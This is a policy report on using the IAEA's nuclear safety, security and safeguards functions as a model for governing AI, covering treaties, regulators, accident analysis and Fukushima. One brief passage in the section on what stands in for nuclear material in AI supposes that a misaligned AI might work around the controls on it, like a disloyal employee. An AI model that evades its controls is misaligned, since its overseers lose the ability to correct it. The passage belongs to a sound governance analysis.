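# Nuclear safety, security and safeguards as a model for governing AI

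## What the three nuclear functions are and why AI is compared with them

Governments divide the control of nuclear energy into three functions. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting their consequences. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or radioactive material. Safeguards are the checks international inspectors use to verify that a state does not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons. People in the field call these three functions "3S", or the triad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, works on all three, but its powers in each are very different.

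Since 2023, AI executives, the UN Secretary-General and some researchers have suggested the IAEA as a model for governing advanced AI. Early calls referred to the agency as a whole, but its work consists of three functions (safety, security and safeguards) with separate histories and methods. Anyone who wants to adapt one of its tools for AI needs to know which function the tool was made for.

### Three sources of danger

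The three functions are easiest to tell apart by where the danger comes from. *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)* (Sanders, Pope and colleagues, 2015) follows a division from nuclear law. Safety deals with unintended events that release radiation, whether caused by system failure, human error or natural disaster. Security deals with intentional misuse by people or groups other than states, including plant employees. Safeguards deal with what a state might do to acquire nuclear weapons.

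The functions are harder to tell apart by their aims. Sanders and colleagues also write that the objective of security is to protect materials and facilities from malevolent people, and that of safeguards is to protect people and the environment from malevolent people. The difference depends on who the malevolent people are, and for safeguards the suspect is the government that licenses the plant.

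The official definitions of safety and security overlap. The IAEA acknowledges in its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) that there is no exact distinction between them. Security concerns intentional acts, while safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause". Sabotage of a cooling system is therefore a security problem because it is intentional, and a safety problem because it may release radioactive material. Safeguards are more clearly separate on paper. The IAEA excludes the protection of material for reasons of non-proliferation from both its safety standards and its security guidance, and handles it through agreements with states, above all the comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under such an agreement, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, for the sole purpose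 of verifying that none of it goes into nuclear explosives.

### One vault, three sets of questions

Suppose a plant has extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel and keeps it as powder, in cans, in a vault.

A safety engineer asks whether a can of nuclear material could leak dust that workers would breathe in, whether the cans are far enough apart to prevent a chain reaction, and what a fire would do. She assumes that nobody wants any of this to happen.

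A security planner assumes that someone wants to steal the plutonium stored in a vault. The planner asks who might try, how well armed they would be, whether any of them already works at the site, and how long the doors would hold before help arrived. A vault containing two kilograms of plutonium or more falls into the highest of the IAEA's three categories for physical protection.

A safeguards inspector starts from the possibility that the state itself will take the material. The inspector checks whether all the declared cans are there, whether their contents match their labels, and whether there is an undeclared vault. The guards and alarms that a security planner relies on are of little help, because the guards may answer to the government under inspection. The inspector needs measurements, seals and cameras that the government cannot alter without being detected.

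These jobs can conflict over access to the vault. Sanders and colleagues point out that safety and security both restrict physical access to nuclear material, whereas safeguards require access. Information causes less conflict. All three groups need to know what is in the vault and can gain from sharing their readings, but the details of the locks and guard rotas have to stay secret.

### Why material is the bottleneck for a bomb

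A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose nuclei split when neutrons of any energy, even slow ones, strike them. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. An element's atoms come in variants called isotopes, which differ in mass, and only some isotopes are fissile. Natural uranium is about 0.7% fissile uranium-235 and about 99.3% uranium-238, which is not fissile.

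One route to weapons material is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The IAEA calls uranium with 20% or more of that isotope high enriched and classes it as "direct use" material, meaning it can be used in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or transmutation.

The other route uses a reactor. When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239, which is fissile, after two radioactive decays. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces, so anyone who wants a usable amount has to make it. It leaves the reactor in spent fuel, mixed with fission products, the highly radioactive fragments of split atoms. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium and uranium from those fragments. The IAEA counts plutonium as direct use material even inside spent fuel, but turning it into weapon parts takes more time and effort than if it were already separated.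 Once it has been separated and stored as powder, most of that obstacle is gone, which is why stores of separated plutonium worry security planners and inspectors so much.

Both routes require specialised industrial plants, and a nuclear weapon cannot be built without the material these plants produce, even by a government that has the physicists, the design and the conventional explosives. Verification can therefore concentrate on the material rather than on published knowledge. Inspectors can weigh the material, and if someone removes some from a vault, less remains there. The IAEA sets its inspection goals using a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the making of one explosive device cannot be excluded. It differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for losses during processing.

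### What stands in for the material in AI

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, meaning processing power and the chips that supply it. After training, the weights are a computer file. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and the original owner still has it too.

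AI has no obvious equivalent of plutonium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that proposals modelled on non-proliferation concentrate on the supply chain for advanced chips, by analogy with the control of fissile material, and that some add measures to secure model weights. Chips, like plutonium, are physical objects that an inspector can count. But they are closer to the machines in an enrichment plant than to its product, since they make the dangerous thing and can then be used to make another. Model weights are closer to the product and are what a thief would want, but a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Fissile material is both essential to a nuclear weapon and detectably missing when stolen, whereas in AI those two properties belong to different objects.

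The questions about the vault also apply to a data centre. A safety engineer would ask what unintended harm the model could cause. A security planner would ask who could copy the weights or tamper with them. A safeguards inspector would ask whether a government, or a company under its authority, is training an undeclared model.

A misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, has no counterpart among nuclear materials, because plutonium has no aims. Harm from such a system would resemble an accident in that no human planned it, but the system may also work around the controls on it, as a disloyal employee might. Misaligned AI therefore does not fit easily into a scheme that sorts dangers into events, malicious people and states.

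AI companies commonly use "safeguards" to mean protections built into their products, such as filters that block dangerous requests. In nuclear terms, most of these protections would belong to safety or security, and they don't verify anything about a state. This report uses "safeguards" in its nuclear sense and calls a protection built into an AI product a "mitigation".

### How the three functions grew up separately

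Nobody designed nuclear safety, security and safeguards as a single system. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), a joint report by its safety and security advisory groups, describes those two functions as having evolved separately, in response to different threats. Safeguards have their own history, which the *Safeguards Glossary* sets out document by document.

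| Date | Event | Function most affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–57 | States approve the IAEA Statute in October 1956, and it enters into force in July 1957. It provides for safeguards and for safety standards. | Safeguards, safety |
| 1961 | The IAEA's Board of Governors approves the first safeguards document, which covers only smaller reactors and small research facilities. | Safeguards |
| 1968–70 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature in 1968 and enters into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons undertake to accept safeguards. | Safeguards |
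| 1971 | The Board approves INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. | Safeguards |
| 1972 | The first international recommendations on physical protection appear in March. The updated version of 1975 deals only with theft. | Security |
| 1986 | The Chernobyl reactor accident spreads radioactive material across borders. States adopt conventions on early notification and on assistance within the year. | Safety |
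| 1997 | The Board approves the model Additional Protocol, which strengthens the IAEA's legal authority to verify. | Safeguards |
| 2001 | After the attacks of 11 September, IAEA member states agree to speed up work on security. New legal instruments follow in 2005. | Security |

Safeguards developed first because the fear that civil nuclear material would end up in weapons was a main reason for founding the agency. Safety was in the Statute from the beginning, but governments regarded it as their own affair for another thirty years, until the Chernobyl accident contaminated neighbouring countries. Governments shared little about security because describing guard arrangements to others weakens them, and this slowed its development. The attacks of September 2001 did not target nuclear sites, but they led governments to give security a higher priority.

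The separation remains even though its original causes are gone. Five committees and a commission support the drafting of the IAEA's safety standards, and one committee supports its security guidance. According to the IAEA's *In nuclear safety and security, what is meant by a cliff edge effect?*, the 2022 glossary quoted above was the first attempt to harmonise the two fields' terms. The agency issued it as an interim edition because some definitions still clashed. The division into three has decades of practice behind it, but some of its boundaries are products of history, and someone designing an AI regime has no reason to copy those.

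### How the comparison entered AI policy

Scholars have been drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history since at least 2015, the date of the earliest studies Hatz discusses. Their reasons are fairly consistent. Both technologies have civil and military uses, could harm whole societies, and have led great powers to compete.

The idea reached high-level politics in the spring of 2023. In mid-May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for a new agency to license the development of large models, Quartz reported. On 22 May he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even a general human-level system. An international authority would inspect systems above some threshold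 of capability or compute, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and levels of security. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable.

That proposal calls for a considerably stronger institution than the IAEA, the body OpenAI named. It combines the three functions in a single sentence and gives one body authority over all of them. It also applies to development "efforts", which in practice means companies, whereas the IAEA makes safeguards agreements with states and can only recommend its safety standards and security guidance to them.

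António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea three weeks later. His prepared text for 12 June, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), cited AI developers' warnings that put the threat from AI on a par with nuclear war. According to TRT World, he told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

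By July he had widened the comparison. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The aviation body sets technical standards and the climate panel assesses research, but neither checks whether a state is secretly building weapons. He also said AI would be hard to govern because powerful AI models were already available to the public, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace".

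Critics have since used such differences to argue against the whole analogy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close likeness, because we learn something by finding that a successful nuclear measure would fail for AI. This seems right, provided that the comparison is made task by task. The general question of whether AI is like nuclear technology has no useful answer, but we can work out whether an inspector could count model weights as she counts cans of plutonium.

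### The decisions a regime-builder faces

The designer of an AI governance system first has to decide whether the developer, its government or an international body is responsible for each function, and how legally binding the rules are. The designer then has to decide which accidents a developer must be able to withstand, how strongly to protect an asset given what a thief could do with it, and what to count when someone can steal a copy and leave the original in place. If states make promises to one another, somebody has to check their declarations and look for omissions, and inspectors need access that doesn't expose commercial or military secrets.

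Other choices concern the people who run the system daily. An accident report is most useful when shared widely, but a report on a break-in may help the next intruder, so the two may need different channels. Staff need to make a habit of being open about mistakes but discreet about defences. Measures for one function will obstruct another. Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by considering all three functions before construction, but someone must have the authority to settle the rest. The remaining questions are where a misaligned AI fits in a scheme built for inert material, and whether one international agency or several should handle the three functions.

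## Deciding who is responsible for each function

The company licensed to run a nuclear plant has primary responsibility for its safety and security. A national regulator issues the licence and inspects the plant. The IAEA has a legal right to inspect under safeguards agreements, but in safety and security it publishes voluntary guidance and sends review missions when a state asks for them.

### What the IAEA may do

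The governments that negotiated the IAEA's Statute in 1956 envisaged a rather different agency, one that would receive nuclear material from its members and supply it to states with approved projects. A state that accepted this help would also accept control. In an assisted project, the agency may examine the facility's design, require health and safety measures, and send inspectors with access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. The inspectors check that the state is following the safety measures and keeping its promise not to use the help for military purposes. Outside assisted projects, the agency applies its safety standards or safeguards under the Statute only if the states concerned ask.

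The Statute therefore lets the agency inspect for safety, but this power depends on the agency having something to supply. The agency never became a major supplier of nuclear material, so the power has had little practical effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave safeguards a separate legal basis, so that they applied regardless of who had supplied the material.

Security barely appears in the Statute. The IAEA must protect material in its own possession against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, but it has no such duty in member states. The agency's advisory groups on safety and security recall an early discussion about whether security belonged in its programme, and member states have since decided that it does.

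| | Safety | Security | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main treaties | Conventions on early notification and on assistance (1986); Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994); Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste (1997) | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (in force 1987) and its Amendment (2005); nuclear terrorism convention (2005) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968); comprehensive safeguards agreements; Additional Protocols |
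| Binding? | Yes, but the duties are general. The IAEA's detailed standards are voluntary. | Yes, but the duties are general. The IAEA's detailed guidance is voluntary. | Yes. States choose whether to conclude an Additional Protocol, which then binds them. |
| Who acts | Licence holder | Licence holder, with police, intelligence services and border guards | Licence holder keeps the accounts; the state declares them |
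| Who checks | National regulator; other governments review the state's reports; IAEA missions on request | National authority; IAEA missions on request | IAEA inspectors, by legal right |
| Who pays | Licence holder for the plant; IAEA budget for the secretariat of the safety convention's meetings | Licence holder and state; donors for much of the IAEA's help | Licence holder and state for the accounts; IAEA members jointly for inspections |

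All three functions have binding treaties, but safeguards differ in giving an outsider the right to check compliance. Under the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can cut off the agency's assistance but leaves any heavier penalty to governments. A state that runs an unsafe reactor without the agency's help faces no comparable procedure.

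Funding also affects how independent a check can be. IAEA members share the cost of safeguards on a scale modelled on the UN's, so an inspected state does not hire its own inspectors, though it does have a say in their budget, which needs a two-thirds majority to pass. The state and the industry pay most security costs. In Britain, industry funds the armed police force that responds to attacks on civil nuclear sites, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Ensuring Safety, Security and Safeguards in Nuclear Power* (2013). The IAEA's security work has relied heavily on donations to a fund it set up in 2002.

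### Why the safety conventions have no inspectors

Even after Chernobyl, governments did not conclude that foreigners should inspect their reactors. Under the two conventions of 1986, a state must warn others after an accident, and states can help one another. A treaty on preventing accidents took another eight years.

That treaty is the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Its preamble, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*, places responsibility on the state with jurisdiction over the plant and describes the treaty as an "incentive Convention". The convention commits states to safety principles and leaves detailed standards to guidelines. Each state must have a licensing system and a regulator with adequate powers, money and staff, and must make the licence holder primarily responsible for safety. Each state must also report at least every three years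 to the other parties, who discuss one another's reports in confidential meetings. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear threats, notes that the convention has no verification provisions.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is designed on the assumption that governments already want safe reactors and will improve when their peers criticise them. This is reasonable for accidents, since the country where one happens is usually harmed most. The assumption is weaker where safety is expensive and the government has reasons to believe its own assurances. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, points out that Japan claimed in its 2010 report to have ensured that the convention was implemented. The Fukushima accident happened the following year, and in retrospect Japan appears to have fallen short of the convention's provisions on regulatory independence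 and the siting of plants.

After Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland made a narrower proposal, an amendment that would have set safety targets for new and existing reactors.

Hibbs's account of why that failed suggests that sovereignty was only part of the problem. Few governments objected in principle to the targets for new reactors, but the United States and others said they would have to close old ones because modern features would be too expensive or impossible to fit. European states had required continual upgrades for years, when regulated electricity markets made the cost bearable. American regulators had relied more on cheaper measures that they considered effective. Reactor vendors, whose designs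 handled molten fuel in different ways, also lobbied their governments for rules that would not favour a competitor.

In February 2015 the parties settled for the non-binding Vienna Declaration. Under it, new plants should be designed to prevent accidents and avoid large or early radioactive releases, while existing plants should receive regular assessments and "reasonably practicable" improvements. France's regulator regretted that this added nothing to states' legal obligations. Defenders argued that some nuclear states would leave a convention with compulsory technical requirements. That argument is hard to dismiss, because a strict treaty does little for safety if the countries with the oldest reactors stay out of it.

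### Why terrorism did not change this for security

Governments kept nuclear security national partly because it requires secrecy. It also depends on police, intelligence services and sometimes soldiers, which governments do not place under an international agency.

The first convention on physical protection, in force from 1987, set obligations for protecting nuclear material in international transport, where responsibility passes from one state to another. It recognised that material used or stored within a country also needed protection, but did not specify how to provide it. In 1999, amid concern about trafficking, the IAEA's Director General asked a group of experts whether the convention needed revision. According to Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), the group could not reach consensus on this after 18 months, though everyone agreed that protection had to improve.

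In May 2001 the experts recommended drafting a "well-defined amendment" and specified what it should leave out (IAEA, 2001). It would not require reports to the international community, peer review, international oversight, or use of the agency's recommendations on physical protection. It would not even instruct states to give those recommendations "due consideration". It also would not cover military material.

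The attacks of 11 September came four months later, but a drafting meeting in December still ended without agreement, as Wagner reported for the Arms Control Association. The association's *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves* reports that at the time, no multilateral treaty required states to protect reactors from terrorist attack, and IAEA inspectors did not check whether anyone followed the agency's recommendations on sabotage.

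States finally adopted the amendment in July 2005. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006) extends the convention to domestic use and storage and to the sabotage of nuclear facilities. Each state must set up a protection system and a competent authority, and apply a list of principles as far as is "reasonable and practicable". Responsibility for the whole system "rests entirely with that State". The amendment gives no outside body a right to inspect, and it did not enter into force until 2016.

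The other instruments of the period similarly give tasks to legislatures, courts and customs officers. The nuclear terrorism convention of 2005 requires its parties to criminalize certain acts under national law. UN Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to maintain border controls and law enforcement against trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and related materials. Criminal law let states cooperate against terrorists without opening their guard arrangements to one another's scrutiny.

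Safeguards could not work this way, because the state itself may be the one breaking the rules. A state normally shares the aims of safety and security rules, although it may spend less on meeting them than its neighbours would like.

### One national regulator or several

Each state also has to decide who regulates safety, security and safeguards within its borders. According to the IAEA's advisory groups, Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States have one regulator for all three functions. Australia and France have two, one for safety and another for both security and the control of nuclear material. Some other countries divide the work by substance, with one body for nuclear material and another for the radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry. The advisory groups see a trend towards single regulators.

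In 2025, France and Australia still divided nuclear regulation between separate bodies. That January, France merged its safety regulator with the institute that had given it technical advice, but a defence and security office in the ministry responsible for energy remained in charge of protecting nuclear material. In Australia, one agency regulates the safety of the federal government's nuclear facilities, while the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office handles security and safeguards. Australia has also legislated for a third body to regulate the safety of its planned nuclear-powered submarines.

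The main argument for a single regulator is that one body oversees the whole plant. At a 2018 meeting summarised in the IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface*, some states reported that their regulator uses both safety and security expertise in all its guides, an approach they called "one organization — one culture". A single regulator can license and inspect a plant for safety and security together, and is less likely to issue conflicting rules. Participants also warned about different styles of regulation. If one regulator prescribes exact measures while another sets goals and lets the company choose the means, the company may end up with two methods for much the same job.

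Separate bodies have advantages too. Security regulators depend on intelligence services to tell them who might attack, and they work with less publicity than safety regulators, who may have to consult the public and publish technical documents. It can be easier to protect secrets in an organisation built for that purpose. A separate body also has its own budget and a head who can complain when security gets too little attention. Even a merged regulator would not include the police and intelligence services.

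When several bodies share responsibility, the typical failure is that each assumes another is dealing with a problem, or makes a decision without understanding how it affects the others' work. Rivalry makes this worse, since an agency protecting its authority will be slow to share what it knows. But participants at the IAEA meeting had also seen staff work in isolation from each other within single regulators.

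Britain's nuclear safety regulator took on civil nuclear security and safeguards from 2007. Six years later Mark Bassett, its deputy chief inspector, told a conference described by the European Nuclear Society that work towards an integrated approach was still under way. Different laws governed the functions, but he thought the real issue was "cultural, not legal".

A merger can also leave the less established function short of money and attention. The IAEA has a similar imbalance on a larger scale, and its advisory groups acknowledge that states put more effort into the safety standards than into the security guidance. Roger Howsley, then head of the World Institute for Nuclear Security, similarly told the British conference that most nuclear companies' boards had committees for finance, environment and safety, but very few had one for security.

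A single regulator seems the better default for a new field, provided each function has its own budget and a senior official to speak for it. But the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from regulators describing their own arrangements, and nobody in these accounts compares accident or theft rates under the two models.

### Keeping promotion away from regulation

Whether one body should handle both safety and security is a matter of judgement. Bodies that both regulate and promote a technology have a much worse record, and the best-known example is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

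Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime atomic programme. In 1954 it opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to regulate it. The commissioners who decided whether reactors were safe enough therefore also wanted them built. By the late 1960s critics were saying that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak.

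The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the AEC. In January 1975, the AEC's licensing and inspection work passed to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The AEC's research, development and weapons work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress kept safety and security under one regulator, and the NRC's *Treaties and Conventions* describes the commission as the independent regulator of both at civilian nuclear facilities.

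States later wrote this separation into international law. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, and the amended convention on physical protection applies a similar principle to the security authority. A treaty provision alone is not enough, since Japan kept its regulator within the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident.

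The IAEA still has a double mandate. Its Statute says it should seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and also try to ensure that its help serves no military purpose. This is less dangerous than the AEC's position because the IAEA does not license power plants, and wanting more reactors has little bearing on checking that all the plutonium is accounted for. It might make officials reluctant to accuse a government they work with, but the Board, which is made up of member states, makes the formal decision.

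Promotion also helped make inspection acceptable. The IAEA's founders tied control to technical help, which gave poorer states a reason to join. An AI agency might need a similar bargain, perhaps by giving states without advanced AI industries access to models or computing power. But the body OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have audited AI systems and restricted their deployment. If such a body also had to spread the technology, it would be closer to the AEC than to the IAEA.

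### What AI regulators could keep national

The nuclear arrangements suggest that if the party responsible for following an AI rule is also the party the rule is meant to catch, someone else has to check compliance. A company's national regulator can do this for the company, but a government has to be checked by a body it does not control.

AI safety could therefore stay mainly national, with common standards and a duty to report to other governments. The developer would have the main responsibility, as a reactor's operator does, and a regulator would need legal power to inspect the developer's work and stop a release. One difficulty is deciding which country's regulator should have this power, because a reactor stays in one country, while a company based in one country can train a model in a second, run it in a third and sell access everywhere. If the developer publishes the weights, no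 licence holder controls every copy. The nuclear formula gives responsibility to the state "having jurisdiction", and that term would have to be defined for AI before the formula could be used.

Harm from AI can also cross borders quickly, which strengthens the case for a binding minimum. Governments resisted the safety targets in the Swiss amendment largely because they already had reactors that might fail them, which suggests agreeing on a minimum for AI early. AI models have much shorter lives than reactors, so a rule for new models would soon cover most of those in use. But companies will still defend data centres and methods they have invested in heavily.

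Security could remain a national responsibility for many of the same reasons as in the nuclear field. A company cannot judge the threat from foreign intelligence services on its own, and its government will not share all it knows with an international body. Other countries still have an interest in the result, since a stolen model could do harm anywhere. They could ask each government to name a responsible authority and confirm that it has tested a developer's defences, without asking for the details. Even this would go further than the experts were willing to accept in 2001.

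An international inspectorate becomes necessary if governments make promises to one another about their own conduct, such as not training models above an agreed level of compute. No national regulator can credibly clear its own government of breaking such a promise. Without an agreement of this kind, an inspectorate would have nothing to verify. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civilian plants, although NTI records that India wanted it to cover military ones too. Excluding military use would be difficult for AI because the same model can have both civilian and military uses, so the exemption could cover much of what worries other states.

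Current national practice is some way from this. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, studies both the misuse of AI and the risk of losing control over it. It tests leading models with their developers' cooperation, but has no legal power to demand access or block a release. It is also part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for helping the British AI industry grow. The institute is closer to a nuclear review mission that comes by invitation than to a nuclear regulator. Voluntary access may well help it learn quickly, but to license models it would need new legal powers and would have to move out of the department that promotes the industry.

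## Preventing accidents

A company that wants to run a reactor must convince its national regulator that it has identified the possible accidents and that the plant can cope with them. Most nuclear countries follow much the same procedure, though they differ on how much to rely on calculated probabilities.

### Choosing the accidents

Engineers first list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a failed pump, the loss of the grid connection or an earthquake. They then look for the cases that place the heaviest demands on each safety feature. *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1999 report by the IAEA's safety advisory group, calls these the design basis accidents for that feature.

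Engineers typically test the design of a water-cooled reactor's emergency cooling system against a complete break in the largest coolant pipe. They also assume further failures, for instance that the grid fails at the same moment and one emergency pump does not start. They then calculate whether the remaining pumps can keep the metal tubes around the fuel below a fixed temperature. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* gives 1,200°C as an example of this limit. The plant has to pass the test however unlikely the accident is.

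The list may still be incomplete, so designers add defence in depth, successive levels of protection that each make up for failures in the one before. The IAEA counts five levels in its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). Sound design and construction keep faults rare, and control systems catch most of the remaining faults early. Safety systems such as the emergency pumps deal with design basis accidents. If fuel melts anyway, staff use further equipment to cool it and keep radioactive material inside the containment building. At the last level, authorities outside the plant shelter or evacuate people.

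These levels help only if one event cannot disable several of them. In its training slides, the IAEA (2024) stresses that the systems for design basis accidents should be independent of those for a melting core. It also calls for margins against "cliff edge" effects, where a slightly more severe event has far worse consequences, as when floodwater rises just above a wall.

### How often a core may melt

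Probabilistic safety assessment estimates how likely the whole set of protections is to fail. Analysts multiply the yearly frequency of each starting event by the probability that the protections against it fail. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core to get the core damage frequency.

Suppose an event requiring emergency cooling occurs once in 100 years, and each of two cooling systems fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, the plant loses cooling 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ times a year, or once in 100 million years. Now suppose a flood capable of disabling both systems comes once in 10,000 years. The frequency rises to about 10⁻⁴ a year, ten thousand times higher, almost entirely because of the flood.

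The IAEA's advisory group set a target of less than about 10⁻⁴ severe core damage events per year of operation for existing plants and no more than 10⁻⁵ for future plants. It expected measures for managing severe accidents to make large releases at least ten times rarer than core damage. National practice varies, according to a survey of regulators and technical bodies summarised in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026).

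| Core damage events per reactor-year | Existing reactors | New reactors |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA advisory group | below about 10⁻⁴ | at most 10⁻⁵ |
| China | 10⁻⁴ (objective) | 10⁻⁵ (objective) |
| Hungary | 10⁻⁴ (limit) | 10⁻⁵ (limit) |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵ (objective) | 10⁻⁵ (limit) |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶ (limit) | 10⁻⁶ (limit) |
| Japan, United States | 10⁻⁴ (objective) | no separate figure |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain, Sweden | none set by the regulator | none set by the regulator |

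Even if each reactor's core damage frequency were 10⁻⁴ a year, a fleet of 400 would have one core damage accident every 25 years on average. The actual rate has been somewhat higher. Five power reactors suffered severe core damage at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. This figure is crude because it mixes old and new designs, and because the same tsunami led to three of the five failures.

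The estimates also depend on what analysts include. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticised plant risk studies for considering only the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools is a serious hazard too. Gordon and colleagues still list these pools, and sites with several reactors, among the emerging challenges. France's limit for new plants explicitly excludes malicious acts. Attackers choose when and how to strike, so past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks. Security planners instead work from a description of the attacker, called the design basis threat.

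### From safety case to licence

The company brings its analyses together in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An argument that holds for a reactor on one site may fail for an identical reactor on a coast with larger tsunamis.

The regulator's specialists look for gaps in the company's safety case, repeat some of the calculations and inspect the plant. The regulator usually licenses the plant in steps, from site and construction to operation, and attaches conditions that the company must meet to keep running it. In many countries the company must also review the whole safety case about every ten years against current knowledge and standards. The United States relies on continuous inspection and licence renewal instead.

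### What peer reviewers can force

Regulators can be wrong too, so the nuclear field also uses outside reviewers. For an operational safety mission, the IAEA sends a team of experienced staff from other countries to one plant for about three weeks. They watch people work, compare what they see with the agency's standards and make recommendations. A smaller team returns later to check progress. A regulatory review mission similarly examines a national regulator, including its legal powers, staffing and independence. Plant operators also review one another through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which they founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident, and keep the results largely confidential.

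The Convention on Nuclear Safety adds a review of whole countries. Governments send one another written questions about their national reports and discuss the answers in groups. Each group notes good practices and challenges, and the next report should explain what the country has done about them.

None of these reviewers can close a reactor, impose a fine or insist on entry. They can embarrass a government that ignores them, and they can give a national regulator arguments for something it already wanted to do. A regulator can also make a recommendation binding by turning it into a licence condition. American operators have added a financial incentive. Their own institute rates plants, and their mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. But peer review cannot force action when the government, the regulator and the company all prefer to leave a problem alone.

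### Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received permission to build the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, in 1966. The plant was designed for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. Units 1 to 4 stood ten metres above sea level and units 5 and 6 stood higher, so the new figures did not seem alarming.

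TEPCO also had a much higher estimate of tsunami height. In 2002 a government research body warned that a major tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off the coast, including near Fukushima. When TEPCO's engineers applied this warning to the plant in 2008, they calculated waves of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumption, asked an engineering society to study it further and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO reported the result to the regulator on 7 March 2011.

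Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the site and disabled most of the generators and switchboards, many of which were in basements. The cores of units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. Units 5 and 6 survived because one air-cooled generator, on higher ground, kept working.

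The plant had spare generators, but the flood disabled them together, much as in the calculation above. The emergency measures for a melting core also depended on power, light and instruments that the flood had knocked out.

The regulator had several reasons for not acting. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it depended on the companies for much of its technical knowledge. Under Japanese guidance, designers did not have to consider a long loss of all power, on the assumption that the lines or generators would soon be restored. Measures against severe accidents had been voluntary since 1992, and the regulator had no clear legal power to make old plants meet new standards. Admitting a larger hazard could also have led to lawsuits and long shutdowns. An independent commission of Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was "man-made" and that the companies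 had captured their regulators.

Peer review had not prevented any of this. An IAEA mission in 2007 advised Japan to clarify the roles of its regulator and the separate safety commission that wrote guidelines, but the division of authority was still unclear when the accident happened. In 2010 the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety received Japan's report claiming compliance.

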